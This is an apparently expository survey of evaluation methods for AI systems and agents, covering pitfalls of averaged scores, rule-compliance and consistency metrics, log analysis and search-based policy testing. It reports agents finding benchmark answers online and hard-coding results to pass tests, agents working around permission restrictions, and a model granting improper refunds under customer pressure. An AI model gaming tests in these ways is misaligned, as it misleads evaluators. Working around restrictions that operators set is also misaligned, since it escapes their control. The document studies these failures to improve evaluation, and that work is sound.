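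A single task can also dominate an average of rescaled scores. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues scored their agent on 49 Atari games, with random play at 0% and a professional human tester at 100%. The agent scored 2,539% on Video Pinball and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. The tester had barely beaten random play at pinball (about 17,300 points against 16,300), so the agent's gain over random play was divided by only about 1,000 points. Pinball alone adds 52 percentage points to an average over the 49 games, as much as human-level play on 25 of them.

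### Cells that create false losses

Splitting the results can also mislead if the split depends on the outcome. AI weather models now beat physics-based models on most average measures, but several studies reported that they did worse on extremes. In 2026, a global study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat more than physics-based models did, which looked like a clear case of an average hiding a dangerous loss.

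Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that conclusion. Most of the AI models in those studies produce one number for each place and time, and are trained to give the average of the possible outcomes. The physics-based forecast was usually a single simulated run, which can overshoot or undershoot. Selecting only the occasions when a heat record was broken favours whichever forecast runs hotter. For example, a forecaster who added five degrees to every forecast would look very good on record-breaking days and terrible on all the others.

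The same effect appears within the physics-based system. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts. When a record was broken, the single high-resolution run was warmer than the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time. Its error was also much smaller in those cases, but that doesn't make it the better forecast overall.

A fairer test scores every model's probabilities on all days, including those when no record fell. Wessel and colleagues did this for land temperatures in 2022, defining a record as a temperature above the highest value between 1979 and 2017. For forecasts three days ahead, the record probabilities from two AI models had 24% and 21% less error than those from the physics-based ensemble. Statistically correcting that ensemble reduced its error by 14%. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every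 forecast in the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

This evidence covers one year and one kind of extreme, and the dispute continues. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares three single-number AI models with a physics-based one under common conditions to find out why earlier studies disagreed. It includes record cold and wind. Wessel and colleagues' results also include ordinary losses. Three days ahead, the AI model WeatherGen had 17% less error than the physics-based ensemble over all land, but it did worse in parts of Central Africa and South America and towards the poles. Location is a safe way to define a cell because it is known before the forecast.

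Benchmark designers can make the same mistake if they sort tasks by the baseline's results. Suppose two identical agents each pass every task half the time. On the tasks that one happened to pass, it scores 100% and the other scores about 50%. Something similar happened with the cancellation tasks, where two of the undamaged agent's three passes did not recur. Cells should therefore be defined by features of the task, or by results from separate runs.

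### Other ways to summarise the cells

Publishing every cell loses the least information, but a benchmark with 57 subjects or 90 requirements also needs a summary. The same results can favour the system or the baseline, depending on how they are summarised. Suppose the baseline scores 60 in each of ten equal-sized cells. The system scores 65 in nine and 30 in one, the same differences as in the opening example.

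| Summary | System | Baseline | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61.5 | 60 | System |
| Median | 65 | 60 | System |
| Cells won | 9 | 1 | System |
| Worst cell | 30 | 60 | Baseline |
| Share of cells scoring at least 65 | 90% | 0% | System |
| Share of cells scoring at least 50 | 90% | 100% | Baseline |

The median and the number of cells won hide the loss even more than the mean does, because both would stay the same if the system scored 0 in its worst cell.

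The last two rows are points on a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of cells whose scores reach each threshold. If two curves cross, the system is better at some thresholds and the baseline at others. A profile doesn't show which cell each score came from, so a system that scores 90 on refunds and 40 on bookings has the same profile as a baseline that scores 40 on refunds and 90 on bookings. Designers can avoid this by plotting a profile of the differences between system and baseline in each cell. For the example in the table, that curve would show the system at least level in 90% of the cells and 30 points behind in the rest.

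Summaries also differ in how few task scores can be enough to rank a system first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and doesn't change its other scores. The table gives the median over all models on two well-known benchmarks.

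| Rule for ranking models | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A mean score is easy to exploit because a huge gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. The mean win rate instead takes the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each task and averages it over tasks. This limits what each task can contribute, so a model needs broad success to lead. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first does at least as well on half or more of the tasks.

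The win rate counts a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of 40 points, and it depends on which other models are compared. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. Now add two models that score between them on the third task and below both on the other two. A wins six of its nine comparisons and B wins seven, so B moves ahead although neither model's scores have changed. HELM, a large set of language-model benchmarks, first ranked models by mean win rate, but its 2025 edition switched to the mean score, partly for this reason.

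Whether one model beats another by pairwise majority does not depend on the other models, but the results can form a cycle. Suppose three tasks rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Neither of the collections that Gordienko and colleagues examined had such a cycle at the top of the ranking.

These rules were designed to rank many models, and all four can rank a system first even if it fails badly in one place. The worst-cell score is the only summary here that directly guards against that. It suits uses where one kind of failure is unacceptable however good the other results are. It can be too strict, because improvements outside the worst cell never raise the score. The pass rule in *FrontierCS 2* is a version of it, and strict rules are sensitive to noise. If a program meets all 40 requirements but each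 measurement has an independent 1% chance of a false failure, the program will fail the test about a third of the time.

Some measures don't belong in a common total. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose seven measures of how well people can control a robot, including whether it uses only the abilities it has permission to use and how quickly a person can override it. They argue that these measures can't be inferred from the robot's success at its tasks or reduced to a single number. If a robot delivers parcels quickly by driving through a prohibited zone, its speed doesn't make up for the trespass.

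### Small cells and false alarms

Tables that split results into small groups can be statistically unreliable. In the opening example, the system was 30 points behind on ten cases. If those cases are pass-or-fail and each ran once, 30 points may mean that the system failed three cases that the baseline passed. If the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same side a quarter of the time. The most alarming number in the example is therefore weak evidence that the system is worse than the baseline on those cases.

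Having many cells makes false losses more likely. If a system is truly equal to its baseline, a 95% interval for its lead will lie entirely below zero about 2.5% of the time. With 20 independent cells, at least one will show such a false loss about 40% of the time. Reporting the worst cell's score without an interval exaggerates losses even more. If the system and baseline are equally good and each pass half of all cases, then with 20 cells of ten cases each, the system will on average appear about 40 percentage points behind in its worst cell.

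Two of the seven reversals in Hu and colleagues' results had intervals that excluded zero. Only one of those remained after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it wasn't the RCD and BARO example. Two of the four traffic scenarios have just eight cases each, so a single case changes the score by 12.5 points.

The average is more precise than the score for a single cell because it measures something different, the system's performance across all cases. A precise overall lead of 1.5 points doesn't show how the system does on the ten cases that matter to a particular user. If a cell is too small to show whether the system wins or loses there, the report should mark it "undecided".

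Designers can also make the cells more informative. With pass rates near 50%, a cell needs about 40 cases per side for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point loss, and nearly 400 for a 10-point loss. That is practical for a few cells but not for 90, so designers have to choose beforehand which losses would matter most and write more cases for those. Extra runs can be cheap. Yadav's 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17, including the judging. Repeated runs of the same case reduce the noise from the model, but they can't make up for too few different cases.

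When any of the remaining cells shows a loss, researchers can write new cases for that cell and test both the system and the baseline on them. If the system equals the baseline in all 20 cells, only about one benchmark in 80 will show a false loss that repeats in the second round. The baseline needs new runs too, because its lucky passes in the first round may have caused the apparent loss.

When there is room for only one line, Hu and colleagues suggest reporting the overall lead with its interval, the number of systems won, tied and lost, and the worst result with its interval. For RCD against BARO, the overall lead is 13.5 points (−4.1 to +30.0), with three scenarios won and one lost, and the worst result is −15.4 points (−30.8 to −3.8) under high traffic. The overall lead might be zero, and an operator should check the loss under high traffic before switching.

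## What can a passed test suite leave unseen in an agent's behaviour?

Splitting an average into cells shows which tests a system fails but reveals little about the tests it passes. A pass means that the agent satisfied the oracle once, and oracles for agents usually check only a small part of what the agent did.

### Final state, steps and policy

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her booking to Tuesday. The Tuesday flight costs $60 more, and the airline's written rules require the agent to mention any extra charge and get the customer's agreement before taking payment.

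| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Looks up the booking | Looks up the booking |
| Step 2 | Mentions the $60 and waits for a yes | Charges the card $60 |
| Step 3 | Charges the card $60 | Moves the booking |
| Step 4 | Moves the booking | Tells the customer what it did |
| Final state | Tuesday flight, $60 paid | Tuesday flight, $60 paid |

An oracle that compares the final database with the correct one passes both agents. An oracle that also reads the steps fails Agent B.

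Even the steps Agent A took don't show whether it asks before every charge or only before charges under $100. Both policies produce identical steps in this test, so a tester can tell them apart only by trying another situation, such as a charge of $900.

An evaluator who reads the conversation still needs to check the final state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a testing tool and a benchmark for business tasks, gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty, a failure visible only in the database.

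### Completing a task without breaking a rule

The simplest way to combine outcome and behaviour is to give credit for a completed task only if the agent broke no rule on the way. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed this measure for agents that work in a web browser. They call it Completion under Policy, where "policy" means a written rule. Over $T$ tasks, the score is

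$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[V_t=0]$$

Here $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $V_t$ is the number of violations, and the bracketed term is 1 only when there are none. On the invented booking task, Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.

The benchmark attaches 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record, to 375 tasks. Three agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of the tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke a rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

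WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, kept every rule in about 80% of its completed tasks, compared with just under 60% for AgentWorkflowMemory, the strongest. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager rarely getting far enough for a rule to apply. Ranking agents by violations alone would therefore favour weak agents, and most of all an agent that does nothing.

The rate at which agents completed tasks without breaking any rules fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate ignoring violations hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents cope badly with several constraints at once, but the rate would also fall if the chance of breaking each rule stayed the same as rules were added. An agent that breaks each rule 10% of the time, independently, follows a single rule 90% of the time and all of eight rules 43% of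 the time.

An agent that fails harmlessly and one that fails after deleting a customer's records both score 0 on this measure. Designers therefore need a separate count of violations that includes those in failed tasks. Levy and colleagues also report such a count.

### Succeeding on every run

A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent can pass a test today and fail it tomorrow. Suppose two agents both have an average pass rate of 60%, and each attempts every task five times:

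| | Average | Passed at least once in five | Passed all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 60% of the tasks and never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Passes every task 60% of the time | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Researchers call the third column pass@5 and the last column pass^5. Pass@5 matters more if someone can check each attempt and keep a good one, as a programmer with reliable tests can. For an airline whose agent handles each customer once, with nobody checking, pass^5 is more relevant.

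Estimating pass^k by raising the observed pass rate to the power $k$ gives too high a figure on average. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use a formula without this bias. If an agent passes $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, its estimated chance of passing $k$ in a row is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only passes. With eight passes in ten runs and $k=5$, it is 56/252, or 22%, whereas raising the pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%.

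ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks, set in five fictional companies, and Microsoft ran 12 models on each task 20 times. These are the results for three of them:

| | Average | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models on average, passed only 128 of the 507 tasks in every run. If Kimi is the system and Opus the baseline, Kimi roughly ties on average, wins clearly if one success is enough and loses clearly if every run must succeed. Requiring every run to succeed also counts faults in the test itself against the agent. If the simulated customer or the oracle spoils 1% of runs, a perfect agent passes a task 20 times in a row only 82% of the time.

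Requiring success on just four runs instead of one can change which model ranks first. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), a preprint, cites a May 2026 τ-bench leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 70% on single runs, while Qwen3.5 leads with 56% when all four runs must pass.

A consistent agent can still break rules, since Agent B could charge customers without asking 20 times out of 20. Levy and colleagues therefore also measured consistency and compliance together. AgentWorkflowMemory completed 20% of tasks without a violation when only one of three attempts had to succeed and comply, but only 5% when all three did.

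### The same tasks with fewer permissions

Repeated runs test an agent's policy in one situation, and testers can learn more by keeping the task and changing the situation. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied*, a preprint from the company Accomplish AI. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three levels of permission. At the first level, an agent had full control of the machine. At the second it lost administrator rights, and at the third it was also limited to approved websites and could write to only a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, but agents weren't told about them, so they discovered each one when a command failed.

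All 12 agents had lower success rates and higher costs at the strictest level than at the first, but in very different proportions:

| | Change in success rate, in points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21% |

Seven tasks require something the strictest level forbids, so no agent could pass them. On the other 82, agents lost 2.4 to 13.5 points. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task three times and give no intervals for these losses, so small differences between agents mean little.

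An agent's behaviour can change a great deal without affecting its pass rate. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted one task, compiling a program called CompCert, 100 times at the first level and 100 times at the strictest. Its success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost of a run almost tripled. Davidovich and colleagues read the restricted runs of this task and one other and traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and, for example, built its tools from source code. An employer might welcome these workarounds as resourceful or object to them as evasion, depending on why the restriction was there, but the pass rate doesn't show that they happened.

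The agents also seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the strictest level raised the share of runs that stopped early only from 2.4% to 2.7%. It raised the share that ran out of time from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution from 12.8% to 15.5%.

### Close to the benchmark policy, but poorer

Testers can compare policies directly by measuring how differently the policies act. The result is still an average, and it can mislead in the same way as an average of outcomes. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows this with a simulated hotel.

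The hotel's pricing policy is a table that sets a target price for each combination of time, rooms sold and market conditions. It starts with the same price everywhere. A fixed pricing rule serves as the benchmark, though nobody claims it earns the most possible. An editor then changes the table to repair the policy. The editor gets only a report on 12 broad regions of the table, showing which prices the current policy uses too often or too rarely compared with the benchmark. It never learns the benchmark's price in any particular situation or how much any policy earns.

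Zhu and Chang compared three editors. The first mechanically converts the report into a table. The second, a tree search, tries many edits and develops the most promising ones without using a language model. The third is a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which proposed 2,500 edits over 125 fresh starts. Each resulting policy ran on the same 5,000 new episodes, each a simulated booking period.

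To compare two policies, let $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ be the shares of decisions in which they charge price $a$. The distance between them is

$$D=\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

which runs from 0 for identical price mixes to 2 for mixes with no price in common. Zhu and Chang calculate it in three ways. The pooled distance combines all episodes before comparing the mixes, while the episode distance compares the mixes within each episode and then averages. The reference-state distance compares what the two policies would charge in the situations that the benchmark policy reached.

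Suppose the benchmark always charges $100 in a quiet episode and $150 in a busy one, and another policy does the reverse. Their pooled distance is 0, because both use each price half the time, but their episode distance is 2.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Reference-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
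| Mechanical conversion | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |

Tree search made the best repair as measured by pooled distance, but it earned the least, even less than the policy it was supposed to repair. It sold slightly fewer rooms than the benchmark (75.8% against 77.0%) at a lower average price ($130 against $141). The pooled distance did not show this because it measures how often a policy charges each price, but not when.

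The reference-state distance was no better as a guide to revenue. It put tree search far ahead and placed the language model's policy further from the benchmark than the starting policy is. An edited policy sells rooms at a different pace, so it reaches situations that the benchmark never did, and this distance leaves those situations out. Episode distance picked out the edited policy with the highest revenue, but it too ranked tree search above the starting policy.

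Tree search had only 500 attempts, against 2,500 for the language model, so Zhu and Chang ran two more searches with nearly the same number of attempts as the model. With the extra attempts, the better search reached a pooled distance of 0.074, a far closer match than any policy in the table, but revenue rose only slightly, to 99.70.

Another control gave the language model reports with the regions mixed up. The resulting policy had a pooled distance of 0.294, almost as good as with correct reports, but earned only 94.30. Although this control used only ten fresh starts, the smaller budget is unlikely to explain the difference, because five starts were enough to reach 105.50 with correct reports.

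A small distance from the benchmark policy can't show that a system beats it, because a policy at distance zero can only tie. Distance is still useful when a hotel wants prices that follow an approved, predictable rule. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026), a related paper, describes the reverse failure, in which a policy earns enough but sells too many rooms too cheaply. The language model's policy leans that way, since it came within 0.28 of the benchmark's revenue (interval from 0.69 below to 0.15 above) by filling 79.6% of rooms at an average of $136.

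Zhu and Chang, who both work for the company Blossom AI, used one simulator, one benchmark policy and one main run of the language model. Their results show that a behavioural average can rank policies wrongly, but not how often it does.

### Reading the logs

Few benchmarks fully score the log of what an agent received, did and produced during a run. Mazaheri and Mazaheri reviewed 15 benchmarks and found that nine directly score tool use but none directly scores efficiency. They cite a reanalysis of OSWorld in which the best agent's score falls from 42.5% to 17.4% under a stricter measure that accounts for unnecessary steps.

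Counting one action is sometimes enough to reveal a defect that a test suite misses. The forced-transfer defect described earlier more than doubled the share of conversations with a transfer, while the hand-written suite's pass rate barely changed.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts, violated instructions and technical obstacles. They found false wins, including eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents also hard-coded plausible results into their programs to pass the tests. One agent that was supplied with τ-bench had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for its runs.

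The logs also showed harm that the scores did not reflect, such as an agent booking a flight with the wrong credit card. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Those failures may be false losses, but the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure.

Kirgis and colleagues used logs to check the airline tasks of τ-bench. They started with tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to write instructions for a model judge. After checking the judge's findings by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had reference solutions that conflicted with the airline's written rules, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors.

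Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the benchmark's 50 raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as capability that the benchmark had hidden. But 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4, and 40.0% of 25 is 10, so the agents reliably passed about the same ten tasks either way. The faulty tasks can't fairly count against the agents, but nobody knows how many the agents would pass if those tasks were repaired.

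Their second finding concerns customers who press for an exception to the rules, as they do in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Giving in normally fails the task, so the two models probably failed in different ways, with GPT-4 Turbo's failures more expensive for the airline.

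### What a closer look costs

Checking steps takes a lot of human work. AgentProcessBench, a dataset that Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe, needed 8,509 labels for the steps of 1,000 runs, and its annotators agreed on 89.1% of them. Language models can reduce this work, but they can be poor judges. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to diagnose short invented runs, removing the list of possible answers from the prompt lowered accuracy by 14 to 40 points, to between 54% and 62%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because a simple text-matching rule graded the free-form answers.

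Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. The better results with a list of answers fit that view, and suggest asking a judge narrow questions. But rare violations are still hard to detect reliably. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, a judge that catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of clean runs will flag about 59 runs, nine of which contain real violations. A person then has to read about 59 logs instead of 1,000, but one violation goes undetected. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the logs their judge had flagged, which measures false alarms but not misses.

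How much error is acceptable depends on the question, so Kirgis and colleagues and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) both advise settling the purpose first. When evaluators search logs for deleted databases, they can easily dismiss false alarms, but a miss is serious. To establish whether shortcuts raised a score, they need to limit both false alarms and misses. They also need to compare passed runs with failed ones, because a shortcut that appears only in failed runs hasn't raised the score.

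Step checks can also create false losses by penalising valid but unusual routes. Microsoft warns against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, since an agent might read a support ticket first or skip a redundant lookup. Checks of the final state can also depend on assumptions about how an agent will do the task. On one Terminal-Bench task, restricted agents built the required tool in a folder they could write to, but the oracle checked a different location and failed all 36 runs. After Davidovich and colleagues broadened the check, 29 of the runs passed.

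The safest checks on an agent's steps cover only what the written rules require or forbid. For the airline, that means checking that the customer agreed before the agent charged her card, and accepting the other steps in any order. Some people object that only results matter, so a shortcut that works deserves full credit. This is reasonable if the shortcut would also work for a real customer, but finding the benchmark's answers online would not help one.

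Logs cover only the situations the tests create. Even the most careful reading of how Agent A handled a $60 charge won't show what the agent would do with a $900 charge.

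## How can test cases be found that expose a policy's weaknesses?

People can write tests for situations they think of, such as an airline's agent handling a $900 charge, but a policy has to act in far more situations than they can list. Testers therefore use programs that search for situations in which a policy fails. A search can find thousands of failures in a few hours, but some of them would have happened with any policy.

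Most research on searching for such test cases uses simulated games and robots. The simulator can start a run from any state, which is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as every object's position and speed. The policies are mostly small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards.

### Failures that a better policy would avoid

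Suppose a search starts a simulated spacecraft just above the Moon's surface, falling fast, and it crashes. If no sequence of engine firings could have saved it, the crash reveals nothing about the policy. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, therefore count a state as a bug only if a better policy exists. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the result that policy $\pi$ achieves from state $s$, and $V^{*}(s)$ for the best result that any policy could achieve from there. The state is a bug if the two differ. If only success matters, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a bug is a state where

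$$V^{\pi}(s)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad V^{*}(s)=1$$

This is an avoidable failure.

A failure exposes a weakness in a policy only if it was avoidable, and unavoidable failures can far outnumber avoidable ones. Steinmetz and colleagues tested learned policies on ten standard planning puzzles, starting from states reached by random moves. In seven of the puzzles a policy can always undo its moves, so any failure is avoidable. The other three contain dead ends. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can't cross the painted ones, only 4.6% of the failures were avoidable. The share was 1.1% in a block-stacking puzzle and zero in the third.

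A reference solution settles the question for a benchmark task that people write by hand, but a search generates cases with no solution attached. Testers have four ways to show that a failure was avoidable:

| Evidence | What testers need | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another policy succeeds from the same state | Several trained policies | Weaknesses that all of them share |
| A planner finds a solution | A model of the task and time to search it | Cases too complex to search |
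| The same policy succeeds in a harder version of the case | A change that is certain to make a case harder or easier | Failures with no harder version that the policy solves |
| A trained challenger earns more from the same state | Training data and a measure of reward | Better behaviour that the challenger never learned |

A planner that searches every possibility can also prove that a failure was unavoidable. If the other methods find no way to avoid a failure, one may still exist.

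### Solutions from a planner

Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Deciding whether a state is a bug is in general as hard as finding the best plan from it, and developers tend to train a policy precisely when planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that the tester has to find a solution better than the policy's own, and that optimistic bounds, which are results no policy can exceed, don't help. Planning researchers have many quick ways to calculate such bounds, but a policy that falls short of one may still be doing as well as possible, because the bound itself may be out of reach.

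One of their methods needs only a small search. It starts from the state where the policy fails, tries every sequence of up to two actions, and then lets the policy take over again. If the policy now reaches the goal, the failure was avoidable. In the six puzzles where every move can be undone and the policy failed, this method confirmed between 20% and 98% of the avoidable failures. It works best when the policy makes one bad choice early and would otherwise have succeeded. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks in which an action can have several outcomes and the policy must stay safe.

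### Failing an easier version

Testers can also show that a failure was avoidable without finding a solution themselves. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) use a highway game in which a car has to reach the end of the road without hitting the traffic. If the policy succeeds with five other cars on the road but crashes after the testers remove one, it could have avoided the crash by driving exactly as it did with five. The testers only need to know that removing a car can't make the task harder.

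Metamorphic testing, a method from software testing, checks whether two results relate as they should when nobody knows what either result should be. Here, the two results come from running the same policy from a state and from an easier one. "Easier" needs a strict definition. State $t$ is easier than state $s$ if, for every policy that succeeds from $s$, some policy succeeds from $t$ under the same random events. If the policy under test succeeds from $s$ but fails from $t$, another policy would have succeeded from $t$, so the failure was avoidable.

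Eniser and colleagues start with a state where the policy fails. They add a car at a safe distance, run the policy again with the same random events, and repeat this with up to 500 different additions. If the policy survives any of these harder versions, the original crash was avoidable. They also take a state where the policy succeeds and look for easier versions where it fails. The changes have to be small, because a policy will rarely crash on a quiet road but survive a crowded one.

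The highway game is simple enough that Eniser and colleagues could calculate which failures were avoidable and check their method against the results. The method found 71 of 80 avoidable failures on average. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the policy was well trained, averaging a reward of 175 out of a possible 200. A separate search showed that at least half of the failures found in that game were unavoidable.

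A policy can also fail under one set of random events because of a decision that is sensible on average. To see how often this happened, Eniser and colleagues reran the LunarLander cases with many different random events. In 98% of the cases, the policy still failed more often in the easier version than in the harder one.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into rules that a program can check automatically. One rule for LunarLander is that lowering the ground, which gives the spacecraft more time, should not reduce the number of successful landings. The program plays ten games at each height with matching random events and compares the totals. It found 3,459 distinct violations of this rule and its reverse. The same method works for single decisions. For example, a bank's model that refuses someone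 a loan should still refuse if that person's income falls.

Some expectations that look similar provide weaker evidence. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, suggests increasing gravity and checking that a spacecraft uses more thrust. A spacecraft that doesn't use more thrust may still land safely, so the check can reveal odd behaviour without showing an avoidable failure.

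Designing easier versions of a task takes some knowledge of it, but often very little. For example, an airline agent that can find a booking from a customer's surname should also find it when she gives both her surname and her booking number. For planning problems in which every action has one known effect, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) describes how to generate pairs of harder and easier versions automatically.

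### Where candidates come from

All of these checks need states to try. The simplest source is fuzzing, which began as a way to find software bugs by feeding random input to programs. A fuzzer for policies keeps a pool of starting states. It picks one, alters it slightly, runs the policy from the new state, and adds that state to the pool if the run was interesting. It repeats this until time runs out.

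Fuzzers differ mainly in which states they favour. MDPFuzz, which several of these studies use, favours states that lead to unusual sequences of events and states where a small change greatly affects the reward. Eniser and colleagues keep a state only if it is far enough from every state already in the pool. In LunarLander, this rule cut the number of avoidable failures found in 24 hours from 336 to 59, but most of those lost were close to other failures, and the average distance between failures rose from 1.1 to 1.8.

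Search-based testing uses optimisation to find failures. A search that only maximises the number of failures tends to return the same crash many times with slightly different starting positions. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for different faults, and they use an existing method called quality-diversity search. It gives each candidate a quality score and a description of the behaviour it produces. It then sorts the candidates into a grid by behaviour and keeps only the best one in each square.

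Robotics researchers use quality-diversity search to find many different ways of doing a task well, such as several routes out of a maze. Mazouni and colleagues use it to find a policy's failures instead. They keep the policy fixed, vary the starting state, and treat a low reward as high quality. In three tasks, this found more diverse faults than a dedicated policy-testing method did, without extra testing.

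### Multi-Policy Test Case Selection

A search against one policy produces cases that beat that policy, and they may be easy for every other. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted cases that would be worth reusing on policies nobody has trained yet. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, filters candidates in five steps:

1. A fuzzer or another generator proposes a candidate, which consists of a starting state and a fixed set of random events.
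2. Each of $m$ trained policies plays from that state, and an oracle marks each run as a pass or a failure.
3. The method gives the candidate a difficulty score, based on how many policies failed.
4. It places the candidate in a square of a two-way grid. One axis measures how much the situations that the policies encounter vary. The other measures how confident the policies are about what to do in the starting state.
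5. The candidate replaces the square's current occupant if its difficulty score is higher.

If $f$ of the $m$ policies fail, the score is

$$d=\begin{cases} f/m & \text{if } f<m\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } f=m\end{cases}$$

With five policies, a candidate that four of them fail scores 4/5, or 0.8. A candidate that all five fail scores 0, because nothing shows that it can be solved. If the current occupant of a square scores 0.6, only the first candidate replaces it.

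The rule for unanimous failures keeps impossible cases out of the test suite, but it also discards any solvable case that every selecting policy fails. These may be the most valuable cases, since they could reveal a weakness that a whole family of policies shares. Adding policies helps only if the new ones behave differently. With $m$ policies, the highest possible score is $(m-1)/m$, so going from five policies to six raises it by only 1/30, while the computation needed to run them grows in proportion to their number.

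Betten and colleagues tested the method on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game, ranked them by average reward, and assigned them alternately to a selection group and an evaluation group so that the two groups were about equally strong. They used 15 policies from the selection group to choose test cases, then tested 20 from the evaluation group on those cases. For comparison, they also tested the same 20 on cases chosen because one policy had failed them and another had passed.

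The candidates came either from a genetic search, which repeatedly altered the hardest cases found so far, or from MDPFuzz. The table shows how much higher the evaluating policies' failure rate was on the cases that 15 policies had selected than on those from a single policy:

| Game | Genetic search, in points | MDPFuzz, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | +23 | +5 |
| Breakout | +15 | +17 |
| Seaquest | +14 | +10 |
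| Space Invaders | +6 | +6 |

The MDPFuzz column better reflects ordinary practice. The 15 policies' scores had already steered the genetic search towards difficult states, so even the single-policy selection drew on an unusually hard pool. The rise in Space Invaders is small because the evaluating policies already failed about 88% of the single-policy cases there.

How often a test case that makes one policy fail also makes others fail depends heavily on the game. When Betten and colleagues ran the genetic search against one policy, about 88% of the evaluating policies failed an average case in Space Invaders. In Breakout only about 25% did, so a Breakout test suite built around one policy is a poor test of other policies.

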